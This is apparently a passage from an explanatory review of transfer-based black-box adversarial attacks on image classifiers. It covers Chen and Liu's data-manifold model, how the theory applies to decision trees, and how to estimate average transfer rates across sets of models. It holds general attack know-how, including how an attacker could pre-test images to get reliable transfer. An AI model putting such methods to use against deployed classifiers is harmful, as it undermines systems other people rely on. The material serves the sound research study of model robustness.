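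None of the three parts of the limit includes the target's gradient, so a step-function target isn't ruled out for lacking one. However, the theory requires a common set of parameters that can represent every surrogate and target, with a probability density over that set. A decision tree would have to be represented this way too, and it could differ greatly from a set of neural surrogates. The guarantee also applies to the average over a distribution of targets, so the attack can still fail on the one model an attacker cares about.

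### Leaving the data manifold

In *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Chen and Liu (2023) assume that natural inputs lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, and that inputs of different classes are at least 2λ apart. They also assume that the perturbation budget is smaller than λ and that the target model makes no errors on natural inputs.

They also assume that each classifier's score is a product of two factors. For two classes, the first factor is positive near the inputs the model has learned to put in one class and negative near those of the other. The second depends on the distance D from the input to G, the model's approximation of the shape of the data:

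φ = (r − D)/(r + D)

The constant r is positive. The value of φ is 1 on G, 1/3 at a distance of r/2 from G, 0 at r, and −1/3 at 2r. Beyond r, the second factor reverses the sign of the score, so the model gives the wrong answer even though the first factor is still correct.

If two models have learned roughly the same shape, a step that moves an input away from the data by more than both models' values of r will fool both, even if their gradients aren't aligned. According to Chen and Liu, attacks can transfer from surrogates that classify natural inputs inaccurately, because φ depends on where the data lie and not on their labels.

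Chen and Liu's theory also connects transfer to curvature, but to the curvature of the data manifold, not of a loss or decision boundary. For example, if the data lie on a circle of radius R, every point inside the circle is within R of the data. A model with r greater than R therefore never reverses its answer inside the circle, although an outward step can still fool it. Chen and Liu argue that such limits help explain why transfer rates are hard to improve.

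Support for the model comes from proofs and from its agreement with earlier experiments, but one of its implications looks doubtful. If G lies close to the data manifold, all directions away from the data are about equally dangerous. Random noise points almost entirely away from a low-dimensional manifold, so it should fool a network almost as easily as an adversarial perturbation does, but real networks withstand much more noise. The theory can avoid this problem by letting G extend far from the data in most directions, but then the explanation depends mostly on the shape of G.

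Chen and Liu show that ReLU networks can approximate the classifiers they study and lead to similar results. It is less certain that the theory covers step-function classifiers such as decision trees. The general definition of the two factors is probably loose enough to include some trees, but the main theorems use the specific distance formulas, whose scores change continuously, so they don't directly cover trees.

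### Average transfer over a set of models

An attacker can also estimate transfer without a theory of what causes it, by computing a perturbation on some models and testing it on others. If it fools 14 of 20 test models, the estimated average transfer rate for that perturbation is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points if the models are independent draws. The test uses only the models' predictions, so it can include decision trees and other step-function classifiers.

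The estimate assumes that the real target resembles the test models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the same momentum attack crafted on ResNet-50 succeeded about four times as often against VGG-16 as against a vision transformer. Testing only networks like VGG-16 would badly overstate the risk to the transformer, and adding more such networks would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

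The average also hides differences between attacks. One attack might fool every model on half the images, while another fools half the models on every image. Both have an average transfer rate of 50%. An attacker using the first could test images in advance, send only those that work, and succeed against any model like those in the set. Choosing images can't raise the second attack's chance of success above 50%, because the outcome depends entirely on the target model.
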